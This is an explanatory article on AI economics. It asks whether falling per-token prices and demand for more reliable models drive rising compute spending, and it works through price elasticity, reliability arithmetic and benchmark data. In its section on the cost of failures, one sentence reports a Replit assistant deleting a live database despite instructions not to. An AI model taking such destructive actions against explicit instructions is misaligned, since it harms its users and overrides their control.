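# Does demand for better AI models keep compute spending growing as unit costs fall?

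## What does it mean for AI to get cheaper while spending on it rises?

Large language models are AI systems that read and write text, and businesses now pay for them by the amount they use. The price of any given level of ability in these models has fallen several-fold a year since 2023, but spending on the chips and data centres that run them has risen. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, spent $433 million on computing in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone, according to *Data Insights*, a series from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks the industry. Its computing spending grows about fourfold a year, and that of its rival OpenAI grows about threefold. One explanation is that buyers and developers put their savings into better models. Testing this explanation requires specifying which price has fallen, because people use "cheaper" to refer to at least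 four different prices.

Sellers charge for AI models by the token, a small piece of text that is often a short word or part of a longer one. They quote prices per million tokens, with separate prices for input (what the customer sends) and output (what the model writes back). Output usually costs several times as much as input. Reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer, produce many extra tokens, and the customer pays for those too.

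Compute is the computing work that chips do to train or run AI models. To train a model, a developer feeds it vast amounts of text and practice problems and adjusts it until it performs well. OpenAI used more than 100,000 GPUs, which are specialised chips, to train its GPT-6 Astra model, as Axios reported in *Welcome to the AGI era* (2026). Inference is running a finished model to answer requests. A developer pays for a training run once, no matter how many customers use the model, while inference costs grow with use.

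A frontier model is one of the most capable models on sale at a given time, though data sources use different cutoffs. An open-weight model's files are public, so any company with chips can sell access to it. Capability is how hard a task a model can do at all, and reliability is how often it succeeds at tasks it can do. From here on, quality refers to both.

### Four prices

The price that has fallen steeply is the price at fixed capability, meaning the lowest price per token of any model that reaches a set level of ability. An analyst can track it by choosing a test score, such as the one OpenAI's GPT-4 achieved, and finding the cheapest model at each date that scores at least as high.

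The list price of the newest frontier model has not fallen steadily. OpenAI's *Pricing* still lists GPT-4, from 2023, at $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. GPT-5 costs $1.25 and $10, its successor GPT-5.5 costs $5 and $30, and GPT-6 Astra, from September 2026, costs $10 and $50. The price of OpenAI's newest main model therefore fell a long way and then rose again, to a third of GPT-4's price for input and five sixths of it for output. The company's smallest GPT-5 model costs $0.05 and $0.40. Anthropic's top general model, by contrast, got cheaper in its latest release, at $8 and $40 according to *Claude Fable 5.2*, down from $10 and $50 for the previous version. Du (2026), in *Tiered Super-Moore's Law*, fitted a steady rate of decline to the prices of flagship models and found that it explained about 3% of the variation, whereas prices in the cheapest tier halved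 roughly every 1.1 years. The list prices are better evidence, however, because Du sorts models into tiers by price, and a tier that admits only models above $5 can't show prices falling below that level.

The average price paid is total spending divided by total tokens, so it changes when buyers switch models, even if no seller changes a list price. Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence*, calculated it from OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes requests on to hundreds of models. Through 2025 it stayed close to $1 per million tokens for input and ranged from about $2 to $4 for output, with no downward trend. OpenRouter's customers tend to be start-ups and programmers, and the calculation leaves out the discounts that sellers give for text they have already processed, so the true average may have fallen a little.

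A small example shows how a tenfold price fall can leave that average where it was. Prices are per million tokens.

| Level of ability | Price, year 1 | Tokens, year 1 | Price, year 2 | Tokens, year 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic | $1 | 80 million | $0.10 | none |
| Strong | $10 | 20 million | $1 | 80 million |
| New frontier | not yet on sale | none | $10 | 20 million |
| All tokens | $2.80 average | 100 million | $2.80 average | 100 million |

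Both levels of ability on sale in the first year cost a tenth as much in the second. But every buyer has moved up one level, so total spending is $280 in both years. If they had all stayed at the same level, the average price would have fallen to $0.28 and total spending to $28.

Cost per completed task is the total spent to get one piece of work done correctly, including retries and checking. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, argued at the launch of Astra that token pricing "doesn't make any sense" any more and that customers really want a price per task, as TechRepublic reported in *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra* (2026). He was selling a model with a high token price, but earlier figures support his point. Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) reports that reaching about 27% on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics, took 43 million output tokens with OpenAI's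 o4-mini in April 2025 and 5 million with GPT-5.2 that December. At OpenAI's list prices of $4.40 and $14 per million output tokens, the cost of that result fell from about $190 to $70, or by nearly two thirds, even though the price per token more than tripled.

Cost per task is also an imperfect measure because it depends heavily on the tasks. OpenAI reported that Astra cost roughly 57% less than its predecessor on software engineering work. Artificial Analysis, a testing firm quoted in Willison (2026), found the two about equal on its own coding index. It also found that Astra cost less than half as much per task as Claude Fable 5 for the same score, although Astra and Fable 5 had identical list prices.

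### How fast the price at fixed capability has fallen

The most quoted figure is a thousandfold fall in price over two years. Demirer and colleagues grouped models by their composite score on eight benchmarks (standard tests for models) and tracked the lowest input price in each group. They found this drop for models of GPT-4's class. The fall was, if anything, steeper for later models, which reason before answering.

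Epoch AI ran a similar exercise on six benchmarks and found that prices fell between 9-fold and 900-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the score required. The price of matching GPT-4's score on a set of PhD-level science questions fell 40-fold a year. The cheapest model that could do so cost $37.50 per million tokens in March 2023 and $0.12 in December 2024. The 900-fold figure deserves less weight than it usually gets, because it is based on four models released within seven months. Over that period, the price of matching the score of GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on the same questions fell about 60-fold, from $7.50 to $0.12, and extrapolating that trend to a full year gives 900-fold. Epoch warned that the fastest drops were recent and might not last.

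Later estimates are much lower. *The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) measures the cost of a benchmark result instead of the cost of a token, by multiplying each model's token prices by the number of tokens it used. It covers April 2024 to November 2025 and includes only models that no earlier model had beaten on both price and score. The cost of a given score fell about 5-fold a year on the science questions and about 12-fold on competition mathematics, and the paper summarises the pace as 5- to 10-fold. The central estimate for software engineering was similar, but with only 13 data points, the margin of error was wide enough to include no fall at all. On the science questions, the cost fell 31-fold a year for the highest band of scores and 1.7-fold for the lowest.

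Epoch AI's February 2026 update gives the same estimate, "very roughly" 5- to 10-fold a year. It also says that Epoch's earlier study was not ideal evidence, because it ignored reasoning models and was probably vulnerable to developers tuning their models to the tests. Small models trained to imitate large ones do especially well on benchmarks and tend to be more brittle elsewhere, so even the lower figure may make them look better than they are.

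A fall of 5- to 10-fold a year comes to between 25-fold and 100-fold over two years, well short of a thousandfold. Most of the gap probably comes from counting results instead of tokens and from leaving out the market's first and most volatile year. For most purposes, the figure to use is 5- to 10-fold a year, which is still a very fast fall.

Over the same period, the cost of running the record-holding model rose 3- to 18-fold a year across the three benchmarks, Gundlach and colleagues estimate, though they had only five to seven record-holders for each benchmark. The two trends are compatible. In their example, if the price of inference falls tenfold but one more percentage point of performance takes a hundred times as much inference, the new record costs ten times as much as the old one.

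### From prices to spending

Two identities connect these prices to the amount of computing.

**Token spending = average price paid × tokens used**

**Compute used = (tokens used × compute per token) + compute for training and research**

Customer spending on AI can change at a different rate from the compute used to serve those customers. Suppose customers spend the same amount two years in a row, but the average price per token halves, so they get twice as many tokens. If each token takes as much compute as before, total inference compute doubles. If the price halved because each token now takes half the compute, total inference compute stays the same.

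The cause of a price fall therefore matters as much as its size. Gundlach and colleagues split the decline into cheaper hardware, thinner profit margins and better methods, and attribute the largest part, about threefold a year, to better methods. One is the mixture-of-experts design, which uses only a fraction of the model for each token. In a model by the Chinese company DeepSeek, 37 billion of 671 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that make up a model) are active at a time, which Du counts as an 18-fold cut in compute per token. Such savings reduce the need for chips unless buyers use more tokens or move to bigger models. Epoch AI estimates that capacity to run AI agents worldwide grew 4.6-fold in the year to late 2026 while compute capacity grew 2.6-fold, so a unit of compute could serve nearly 1.8 times as much of that work as a year earlier.

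Customers are not billed for training or research, which developers can fund with investors' money years before any revenue arrives. The compute used to train frontier models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*. Growth in training and research can raise total compute even if customers spend no more on tokens than the year before.

Compute spending is the amount of compute multiplied by its unit price, which depends on what chips cost to buy or rent. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grows 2.5-fold a year and that a dollar spent on chips buys 49% more performance each year. Dividing 2.5 by 1.49 implies that spending on chips rises by very roughly two thirds a year.

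### When a price cut raises spending

Whether lower prices alone can produce growth like that depends on how strongly buyers respond. The price elasticity of demand, *e*, measures this response as the percentage by which the quantity bought rises when the price falls by 1%. After a 1% price cut, buyers buy *e*% more tokens and pay 1% less for each, so their spending changes by about *e* − 1 percent. Spending rises if *e* is greater than one, stays level if *e* equals one, and falls if *e* is less than one.

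Calculating the effect of a large price cut requires the full formula, because percentage changes compound. If elasticity is constant at *e*, the quantity bought is Q = A × P^(−*e*), where P is the price and A stands for everything else that affects demand. Spending is price times quantity, or A × P^(1−*e*), so, as before, a lower price raises spending only when *e* exceeds one. Halving the price multiplies the number of tokens bought by 2^*e* and spending by 2^(*e*−1). Customers who initially bought 100 million tokens at $1 per million would end up as follows.

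| Elasticity | Tokens after the price halves | Spending, from $100 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 141 million | $71 |
| 1 | 200 million | $100 |
| 1.5 | 283 million | $141 |

(The shortcut of multiplying a 50% cut by 1.5 gives only 75% more tokens and a bill of $87.50, which gets even the direction wrong.)

The same rule applies to compute use when tokens get cheaper because each one takes less compute. Economists call the extra use that follows an efficiency gain a rebound effect. A rebound so large that total use of the resource rises is called a Jevons paradox, after the economist who described it for coal. If the price of a token falls exactly in line with the compute behind it, a Jevons paradox occurs only if the elasticity of demand is above one. If the price falls because chips got cheaper, any increase in token use raises compute use.

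Because AI prices are falling so steeply, small differences in elasticity have large effects on spending. A tenfold price cut raises spending by 26% if the elasticity is 1.1, but about quadruples it if the elasticity is 1.6. Demirer and colleagues estimate a short-run elasticity just above one.

All of this holds A constant, so it describes buyers who face the same models at lower prices. A better model changes A. In the two-year example above, spending stayed at $280 while the price at fixed capability fell tenfold. An analyst who compared the two would infer an elasticity of exactly one, even though nobody had bought more tokens.

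## What is the argument that demand for better models drives compute spending?

The argument took its current form in January 2025, during a dispute over the Chinese company DeepSeek. Within about a month, DeepSeek released V3, a model that came close to the best American ones on some tasks, and R1, which added step-by-step reasoning. DeepSeek reported that V3's training run took 2.788 million hours of chip time, which comes to $5.576 million at $2 an hour, while American developers were spending billions on chips. Many commentators concluded that the world would need fewer chips, and shares in Nvidia, the leading maker of AI chips, fell by about 17%.

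Part of that reaction came from a bad comparison. The policy analyst Gregory Allen told Congress that the $5.576 million covered only the final, successful run and left out the hundreds of experiments before it. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* that DeepSeek reportedly had chips worth about $1 billion, and that Anthropic's own Claude 3.5 Sonnet had cost a few tens of millions of dollars to train. He guessed that the cost of training a model of a given quality was falling about fourfold a year, which would put V3's cost in line with the trend.

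Still, a fourfold fall every year raises the question that worried Nvidia's shareholders. Why would developers buy more chips if they can train the same model next year for a quarter of the money?

### The compute multiplier

Amodei's argument starts from scaling laws, the finding that training with more compute gives steadily better results. In his made-up example, a model that costs $1 million to train solves 20% of important coding tasks, a $10 million model solves 40% and a $100 million model solves 60%. He calls an improvement in methods or chips a "compute multiplier". A twofold multiplier halves the cost of reaching each score, so the 40% model now costs $5 million and the 60% model costs $50 million. Amodei expects developers to train the $50 million model because smarter systems are worth so much, while people who expected chip sales to fall had the $5 million model in mind. He says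 that developers are limited only by their finances.

The multiplier alone doesn't explain why spending would rise, though. On Amodei's curve, every doubling of the budget adds about six percentage points. Suppose each point is worth $1 million to the developer. It should keep spending until an extra dollar adds only a dollar's worth of improvement, which happens at about $8.7 million. A twofold multiplier raises the score by six points at every budget, but an extra dollar still adds as much as it did before, so the best budget is still about $8.7 million. The developer gets a better model without spending more.

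Spending rises only if each additional point becomes more valuable as the score climbs. Amodei thinks it does, and suggests that another tenfold increase in spending may take a model from an undergraduate's skill to a PhD's. But his essay is mixed on whether spending rises. In one passage companies "spend more, not less", and in another they train smarter models "for the same huge cost we were originally planning to spend". Amodei runs a company that sells these models, so he knows how developers set budgets, but he also benefits if investors believe him.

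### The performance effect

Epoch AI made a similar case in early 2025 and distinguished two kinds of efficiency gain. Some gains mainly produce an "access effect", in which more developers can reach a level the leaders have already reached. Distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one, is mostly of this kind. Other gains still work in the largest training runs and produce a "performance effect", in which a developer can expect a better model from any given amount of compute. This makes a very large run a more attractive investment. Epoch put the main innovations in DeepSeek's V3 in this second group.

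An improvement that only helps small models catch up gives nobody a reason to train a bigger one. It may discourage large training runs by helping rivals undercut the resulting models.

Epoch also described a "substitution effect", in which customers buy more AI as it gets better and cheaper if it can replace other things they pay for, above all human labour. As evidence, it noted that spending on AI compute had risen more than a thousandfold while better methods cut the compute needed for a given result about threefold a year. That history disproves the claim that efficiency always reduces spending, but it doesn't show that efficiency caused the increase, since investors might have spent more anyway.

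Epoch stated that its conclusion depends on AI not being close to the limit of its economic value. If chatbots were already nearly as useful as they would ever be, cheaper methods would just make them cheaper to run. *Efficiency Will Not Lead to Sustainable Reasoning AI* (2025) goes further and describes demand for reasoning models as "virtually unbounded", because extra compute can always allow longer reasoning and more self-correction. But this doesn't show that customers would pay for the extra compute. Thinking for twice as long might raise a model's accuracy from 98% to 98.5%, and many customers wouldn't pay double for that.

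### Demand for the best model

Ethan Ding's August 2025 post *Tokens Are Getting More Expensive* based the argument on what customers want. Ding was writing about start-ups that sold AI products for a flat monthly fee and expected the models behind them to become ten times cheaper. He thought they would be disappointed because people want "the best language model" and "the best model always costs about the same", as quoted in Birchtree's *The cost to run LLM-powered apps is getting out of hand*. In his view, the tenfold savings are real but apply to models that customers have already moved on from.

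The claim about price is roughly right for some sellers. Demirer and colleagues found that new closed models (those whose files are not public) tend to launch at prices similar to their predecessors', and Anthropic charged the same for Claude 4 Sonnet as for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. OpenAI's prices fit the claim less well, because they had fallen steeply by GPT-5's release and have risen since.

A steady price for the best model also depends on its maker staying clearly ahead. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* reported in July 2026 that Meta, SpaceX and the Chinese company Moonshot had all released competitive, much cheaper models within eight days.

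Whether buyers insist on the best model is a separate question. Birchtree broadly agreed with Ding but already raised the possibility that the frontier had become "good enough", because several developers its writer knew were still using Gemini 2.0 Flash, an older and very cheap Google model.

### The premises

Put together, these versions make an argument with five premises.

1. Efficiency gains keep lowering the cost of any given level of ability. This is the least disputed premise, and holds as long as chips and methods keep improving. The price at fixed capability has recently fallen 5- to 10-fold a year.

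2. More compute still produces better models, even at the largest scale. For this to be true, scaling must not have hit a wall, and at least some efficiency gains must work in the biggest training runs as well as in small models.

3. Enough buyers value the improvement at more than it costs them. They needn't be a majority of users, but they must account for a large share of spending, and they must keep finding uses for further improvements. The technology analyst Benedict Evans, in *Ways to think about token pricing*, treats the number of people who will pay for the frontier as an open question. Some uses, he notes, already work well with a small, old model that runs free on a phone.

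4. Developers can charge for the improvement before rivals match it. They don't have long. Zhang, Zhang and Xu (2026), in *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital*, followed sales on the OpenRouter marketplace and found that a typical frontier model's share of revenue halves within twelve weeks. Newer models from rivals take about four fifths of what it loses.

5. Buyers and developers put more than the whole saving back into compute. If they put back exactly what they saved, spending would stay level. For spending to grow, the additional compute has to come out of rising revenue or new investment. Some of that investment is already exposed. Morgan Stanley has warned that up to $300 billion of bonds for data centres could be vulnerable if token prices don't hold up, according to Roytburg (2026), in *The latest ‘crack in the thesis’ for the trillion-dollar AI boom*.

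One premise can fail while the others hold. For example, if buyers want better models but competition drives prices down to cost, use could grow quickly while developers struggle to pay for the next training run. They could then keep spending only as long as investors covered the shortfall.

### Separating quality from price

A simpler explanation is that people use more AI because it is cheaper. In *Three Observations*, published in February 2025, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman wrote that the cost of a given level of AI falls about tenfold a year and that "lower prices lead to much more use". If lower prices alone drove spending, it could keep growing even if models stopped improving.

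A simple demand function shows how the two explanations differ. It is an illustration, and nobody has estimated it for the whole market.

**Tokens bought = A × quality^b × price^(−e)**

Price here means the price of the models that people actually buy, and *e* is the price elasticity. The exponent *b* is the percentage by which the number of tokens rises when quality improves by 1%. Its size depends on the scale used to measure quality, since quality has no natural unit. A now covers everything that affects demand apart from quality and price. Spending is tokens multiplied by price, so if growth rates are in logarithms, which makes them add up, then:

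**Spending growth = growth in A + b × quality growth + (1 − e) × price growth**

Suppose the price halves in a year when spending triples, which is about how fast OpenAI's revenue has been growing. The table shows how much of the increase the price cut can explain.

| Elasticity | Effect of the halved price on spending | Growth that quality and other shifts must supply |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | down 13% | 3.4-fold |
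| 1.1 | up 7% | 2.8-fold |
| 1.6 | up 52% | 2.0-fold |

At an elasticity of 1.1, close to the short-run estimate by Demirer and colleagues, the price cut adds very little to spending. The elasticity would have to be about 2.6 for the price cut alone to triple spending.

Prices on OpenRouter have fallen more slowly than that. Zhang and colleagues calculate that the average price paid there fell 17% a year between February 2024 and October 2026. At an elasticity of 1.1, a fall of that size raises spending by about 2% a year. Over the same period, OpenRouter's weekly volume grew from 12 billion tokens to 164 trillion. Nearly all of that growth must so come from better models or from A, which includes the many customers who were new to OpenRouter.

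Someone who favours the price explanation could reply that a better model at the same price amounts to a price cut. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026) gives this some support. Its quality-adjusted index of the price per token fell by about 40% a year from January 2025 to July 2026. The average list price of the models on sale rose by about 7% a year over the same period, so rising capability accounted for the entire fall.

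If buyers treated better models purely as a discount, a way to get the same work out of fewer tokens, their response to quality would follow the ordinary price elasticity. At an elasticity of 1.1, a 40% fall in the quality-adjusted price would raise spending by about 5%, and the 71% annual fall that Zhang and colleagues estimate would raise it by only 13%. A tripling of spending at that elasticity would therefore require better models to do work that buyers couldn't get from weaker models at any sensible price.

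### What else could be raising demand?

The main difficulty with the argument is the A in the equation. Companies introduce AI to more of their staff, people get into the habit of using it, and programmers write software that calls a model hundreds of times to finish one job. All of this raises use at a given price, just as better models would. Rising use at steady prices could therefore come from better models or simply from the spread of the technology. Epoch AI makes a related point about forecasting, which is that future demand for tokens depends on both capabilities and diffusion, and both are hard to predict.

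Fashion can also raise demand. In early 2026, "tokenmaxxing" became popular among technology companies, and Meta ran an internal competition that rewarded employees for using tokens. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said that something was wrong if an engineer on $500,000 a year wasn't using $250,000 worth of tokens. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that the trend raised revenue at Anthropic and OpenAI before it faded. Amazon and Meta scrapped their leaderboards in May, according to Roytburg, and businesses began to steer staff towards cheaper models. An analyst looking only at the spring figures could easily have mistaken some of this spending for demand for better models.

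Revenue growth after a model launch can have causes other than the model's quality. OpenAI's annualised revenue rose 35% in less than a quarter after it launched GPT-5.6 in July 2026, according to Financial Times figures quoted by Willison (2026), in *Anthropic’s best AI model struggles to attract users as cheaper tools thrive*. But OpenAI also cut the price of one version, GPT-5.6 Luna, by 80% after its launch, and Roytburg reports that the growth in its business revenue seemed to come from a larger market share. Customers who switch from a rival add nothing to total spending. Anthropic's annualised revenue also rose, from $47 billion in May to $65 billion in July, even though its best model was reportedly having trouble attracting users.

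Demirer and colleagues looked for the effect directly by comparing total token use on OpenRouter with the dates of major releases. They saw no unusual jumps except with xAI's Grok Code Fast 1. Claude 3.7 Sonnet took its traffic almost one for one from Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Gemini 2.0 Flash appeared to expand the market, but it was a fast, cheap model, never at the frontier.

These results suggest that each new best model does not set off its own surge of spending, though there could still be a slower effect. Zhang and colleagues estimate that customers take five and a half weeks to make half of their eventual switch to a new model, so most of the response would come after the 20 days that Demirer and colleagues plotted for individual releases. An established model also almost never goes a month without the release of a comparable rival. The delayed effects of these releases would overlap and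 produce a smooth upward trend, which would be hard to distinguish from steady adoption.

Zhang and colleagues find that quality strongly affects which model people choose. A large advantage in capability (one standard deviation among the models on sale) multiplies a model's share of tokens by about fifteen, while a 10% lower price raises it by about 7%. But these figures measure how customers divide their use among models, and they could be just as large in a market that wasn't growing.

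### Evidence that would separate them

Demirer and colleagues say that the ideal experiment for measuring switching between models would be to give a new model to randomly chosen users and withhold it from others. The same experiment would also show whether better models increase total spending. If the users with the new model spent more in total at the same prices, quality would be the cause.

Without an experiment, the best evidence would be billing records that follow the same customers over time. If better models drive spending, existing customers should spend more per employee after an upgrade, even if list prices stay the same and no new staff get access. If adoption is the main cause, most of the growth should come from new customers and from staff who have just gained access.

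Measuring how price affects use requires price changes on models that otherwise stay the same. Comparing different models doesn't work, because the cheaper ones are usually weaker. *State of AI* (2026) compared different models on OpenRouter and found that a 10% lower price was associated with only 0.5–0.7% more use, which probably understates how much buyers care about price. Suitable price changes are rare, since only about 3.5% of paid models on OpenRouter change their list price in a given week. OpenAI's 80% cut to Luna is unusually large, so usage records from before and after it would be valuable.

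Another test is to compare different kinds of work. Zhang and colleagues find that capability affects the choice of model about six times as strongly in programming as in trivia. If quality also drives total demand, growth in programming use should speed up after big improvements, while trivia use should barely change. Programming already accounts for half of the OpenRouter traffic that they could classify, but programmers also tend to try new tools early, so that share alone is weak evidence that quality drives demand.

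Some adoption happens because models have improved, so the effects of adoption and model quality on demand can't be cleanly separated. A company may buy its first coding agent (software that uses a model to write and test programs by itself) only because models have become good enough to run one. Counting that company as adoption would understate the role of quality. One test would be to run an agent that sells well now on the best model from a year earlier. If it still does the job, the new software probably created the demand, but if it keeps failing, the better model accounts for much of the demand.

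## Why do buyers pay for reliability, and why does it take more compute?

Coding agents take many steps to finish one job, so a small gain in reliability at each step can be worth a lot to buyers. If an agent gets each step right 99% of the time, it completes a 100-step job without a mistake only 37% of the time (0.99^100). At 99.9% per step, it does so 90% of the time.

Longer jobs need proportionally lower error rates per step. To finish 90% of its 100-step jobs, an agent can make only about one error per thousand steps. For 1,000-step jobs, the limit is about one per ten thousand.

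This arithmetic assumes that errors are independent, meaning that a mistake at one step doesn't change the chance of a mistake at the next. In practice errors often cluster, for example when an agent misreads its instructions and then gets everything after that wrong. For the same average error rate, clustering concentrates the errors in fewer runs, so more than 37% of runs succeed.

The arithmetic also assumes that one error ruins the job. An agent that runs its own code can detect and fix errors. If it catches and repairs nine out of ten, its effective error rate falls from 1% to 0.1% and its success rate rises from 37% to 90%. If checking a step takes as much compute as doing it, this improvement requires about twice the compute.

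### One weak step

Economists have a standard model of work like this. Kremer (1993), in *The O-Ring Theory of Economic Development*, named it after the seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger, which had thousands of other components. A product takes *n* tasks, and *q* is the share of the product's full value that survives a given task, on average. Leaving out capital, the model is:

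**Expected output = n × B × (q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ)**

B is output per worker when everyone performs perfectly. Because the *q*s multiply, a single *q* near zero brings output close to zero, however well the other tasks are done. Kremer also assumes that quantity can't replace quality, so two mediocre chefs can't do the job of one good chef.

Quality is therefore worth most to firms that already have a lot of it. Suppose a job has ten steps, and a better model raises the success rate of one from 95% to 99%. The improvement adds 1.5% of the job's full value if the other nine steps each succeed 90% of the time, and 3.7% if they each succeed 99% of the time. This is why firms with skilled workers bid the most for another skilled worker in Kremer's model. By the same logic, a company with dependable data, software and staff should be willing to pay the most for a dependable AI model.

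Kremer finds that when production happens in stages, the best workers belong at the end, because a late mistake destroys more finished work. For example, Rembrandt's assistants prepared the canvas and painted most of a figure, and he painted the face and hands. This suggests using cheap models for early drafts and expensive ones for the final stages. But that approach works only if someone catches a bad piece before more work goes into it. If nobody notices a flaw in an agent's plan until the end, an error in the first step wastes as much work as one in the last.

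### The buyer's rule

A buyer choosing between models can compare their expected costs.

**Expected cost = model cost + chance of failure × cost of a failure**

Suppose one model costs $0.10 per task and succeeds 80% of the time, and another costs $2 per task and succeeds 95% of the time. The second model costs $1.90 more per task and avoids 15 failures in every 100 tasks, so it is worth the extra money if a failure costs more than $1.90 ÷ 0.15, or about $12.70. If both prices fall tenfold, that threshold falls to about $1.27.

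| Cost of a failure | $0.10 model | $2 model | Same model at $0.01 | Same model at $0.20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 | $0.30 | $2.05 | $0.21 | $0.25 |
| $5 | $1.10 | $2.25 | $1.01 | $0.45 |
| $100 | $20.10 | $7.00 | $20.01 | $5.20 |

The threshold is low compared with the cost of people's time. At a software engineer's rate of $120 an hour, $12.70 buys about six minutes and $1.27 buys 38 seconds. Failures can also cost far more than the time needed to redo the work. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) mentions an assistant from the software company Replit that deleted a live database despite instructions not to.

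Cheaper compute therefore makes the better model worth buying for more tasks, but that alone doesn't raise spending. When prices fall, the buyer with $5 failures switches to the better model and pays $0.20 per task instead of $0.10. The buyer with $100 failures was already using it and now pays $0.20 instead of $2. Eighteen tasks would have to switch to offset the drop in spending on each task that already used the better model. Spending on high-stakes tasks holds up only if an even better model is available. Suppose a new model succeeds 99% of the time and costs $2 per task. It is a better buy than the 95% model, now at $0.20, whenever a failure costs more than $45, so the buyer with $100 failures goes back to paying $2 per task.

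The rule also assumes that the buyer bears the cost of every failure. If a buyer can spot failures for free and try again, and each try is independent, a success costs on average the price per try divided by the success rate. That is about $0.13 with the cheap model and $2.11 with the better one, so the cheap model is the better choice however important the task is. The better model becomes the better choice again if checking each attempt costs more than about $10, or five minutes of that engineer's time. Reliability is therefore worth most where mistakes are hard to spot or do their harm before anyone can check.

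Reliability becomes more valuable as people hand over more of their work to AI. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that coding assistants spread widely despite their errors because a programmer reviews the output before using it. They argue that an agent failing unpredictably on 10% of tasks may be useful as an assistant but unacceptable when it works alone.

### How compute buys reliability

One way to get more reliable answers is to use a larger model. Each token takes about two arithmetic operations for every parameter in use, so a model that uses twice as many parameters takes about twice as much compute per token. Larger models are usually more accurate, but Rabanser and colleagues found that smaller models often gave equally or more consistent results from one run to the next, perhaps because larger models have more ways to approach a problem.

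A model can also reason for longer before it answers, which uses more output tokens. Rabanser and colleagues found reasoning models generally more reliable than others, although their reliability improved less than their accuracy. Du estimates that reasoning models are 31.5 times the price of other models on average, but this figure is uncertain because it covers only four quarters, and reasoning models were cheaper in one of them.

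A third method is to run the same model several times and take the majority answer. If each try is right 90% of the time and the tries are independent, the majority of three is right 97.2% of the time (0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1). Five tries give 99.1%, so the first two extra tries add 7.2 percentage points and the next two add 1.9. Voting requires answers that a program can compare, such as numbers, and it lowers accuracy if the model is usually wrong. For example, if each try is right 40% of the time, the majority of three is right only 35% of the time.

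Real attempts are far from independent, because a model tends to fail the same tasks repeatedly. METR, a research group that tests how long a task AI agents can complete, gives an example in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. On tasks that take a human expert between 90 minutes and three hours, OpenAI's GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If the mixed tasks succeed half the time, the overall success rate is 50%. With independent attempts and a perfect way to recognise success, three attempts would raise that rate to 87.5%. With METR's pattern, three attempts would raise it only to 62.5%, and more attempts could not raise it above 67%. Majority voting would leave it at 50%.

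Separate checking uses another model, or another run of the same one, to accept or reject each answer. Suppose the first model is right 90% of the time, and the checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 20% of the wrong ones. If the first model tries again after every rejection, 97.7% of the accepted answers are right, and each takes an average of 1.14 attempts. A checker that tends to make the same mistakes as the first model accepts more of the wrong answers. If it accepts 80% of them instead of 20%, accuracy rises only to 91.4%.

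Agents that test and retry check their work against the outside world, for example by running a program and reading the error message. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) measured how much this feedback helps. The team, led from the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), tested six OpenAI and Anthropic models on five benchmarks and let them submit up to 999 answers per attempt. In half of the runs, the models were told whether each answer was correct, and in the other half only that it had been saved.

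On Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge, resubmitting added 25 percentage points to the success rate with feedback and 9 without. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of real programming tasks, it added 16 points with feedback and 13 without. On the other three benchmarks, feedback made no statistically significant difference to success. Users would see smaller gains, partly because the feedback was a perfect check on each answer, which real work seldom offers. Runs without feedback counted as successes if any submitted answer was right, but a user would still have to work out which one. Counting only the first or last answer lowered the scores on most benchmarks.

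### Diminishing returns

In the same experiment, the models could use far more tokens than evaluators usually allow. The gains below are averages across models and both kinds of run.

| Benchmark | Usual token budget | Extended budget | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro (programming) | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| TerminalBench (command-line work) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
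| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

Extra tokens barely helped on the medical questions, where a model can't test its answer. They also helped little with programming, but the usual budgets there were already large. The FrontierMath figure is very uncertain because McFadyen and colleagues used only 12 problems. On Humanity's Last Exam, using 78 times as many tokens raised the score by about 12 points, or a little under two points for each doubling.

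In earlier tests of hacking skills, AISI found that each doubling of the token budget raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. Steady gains in reliability therefore take exponentially more compute, and it makes sense for a buyer to stop when the next doubling would cost more than the failures it would prevent.

A high bill for a single run can even be a sign that the agent is stuck. In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?*, Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) ran eight models four times each on 500 real programming problems. They ranked each model's four runs at a problem by cost and found that accuracy rose a little from the cheapest run to the second cheapest, then levelled off. In the most expensive runs, the agents kept reopening and re-editing the same files. Because stuck agents use a lot of tokens, this doesn't prove that a bigger budget is useless, but it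 does show that an expensive run doesn't guarantee a good result.

### What agents can do at 50% and at 80%

METR's measurements show how much ability a buyer gives up by asking for more reliability. METR times skilled professionals on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It then runs each AI agent several times on every task and fits a curve that predicts the agent's success rate from the time the professionals took. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length, in human time, at which the curve predicts a 50% success rate, and its 80% horizon is the length at which the curve predicts 80%.

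Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* lists both figures from METR's data file as it stood in October 2026, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets.

| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025) | 4.9 hours (2.7–10.4) | 49 minutes (21–105) |
| GPT-5.2 (December 2025) | 5.9 hours (3.3–13.6) | 66 minutes (32–132) |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | 12.0 hours (5.3–60.6) | 70 minutes (27–170) |
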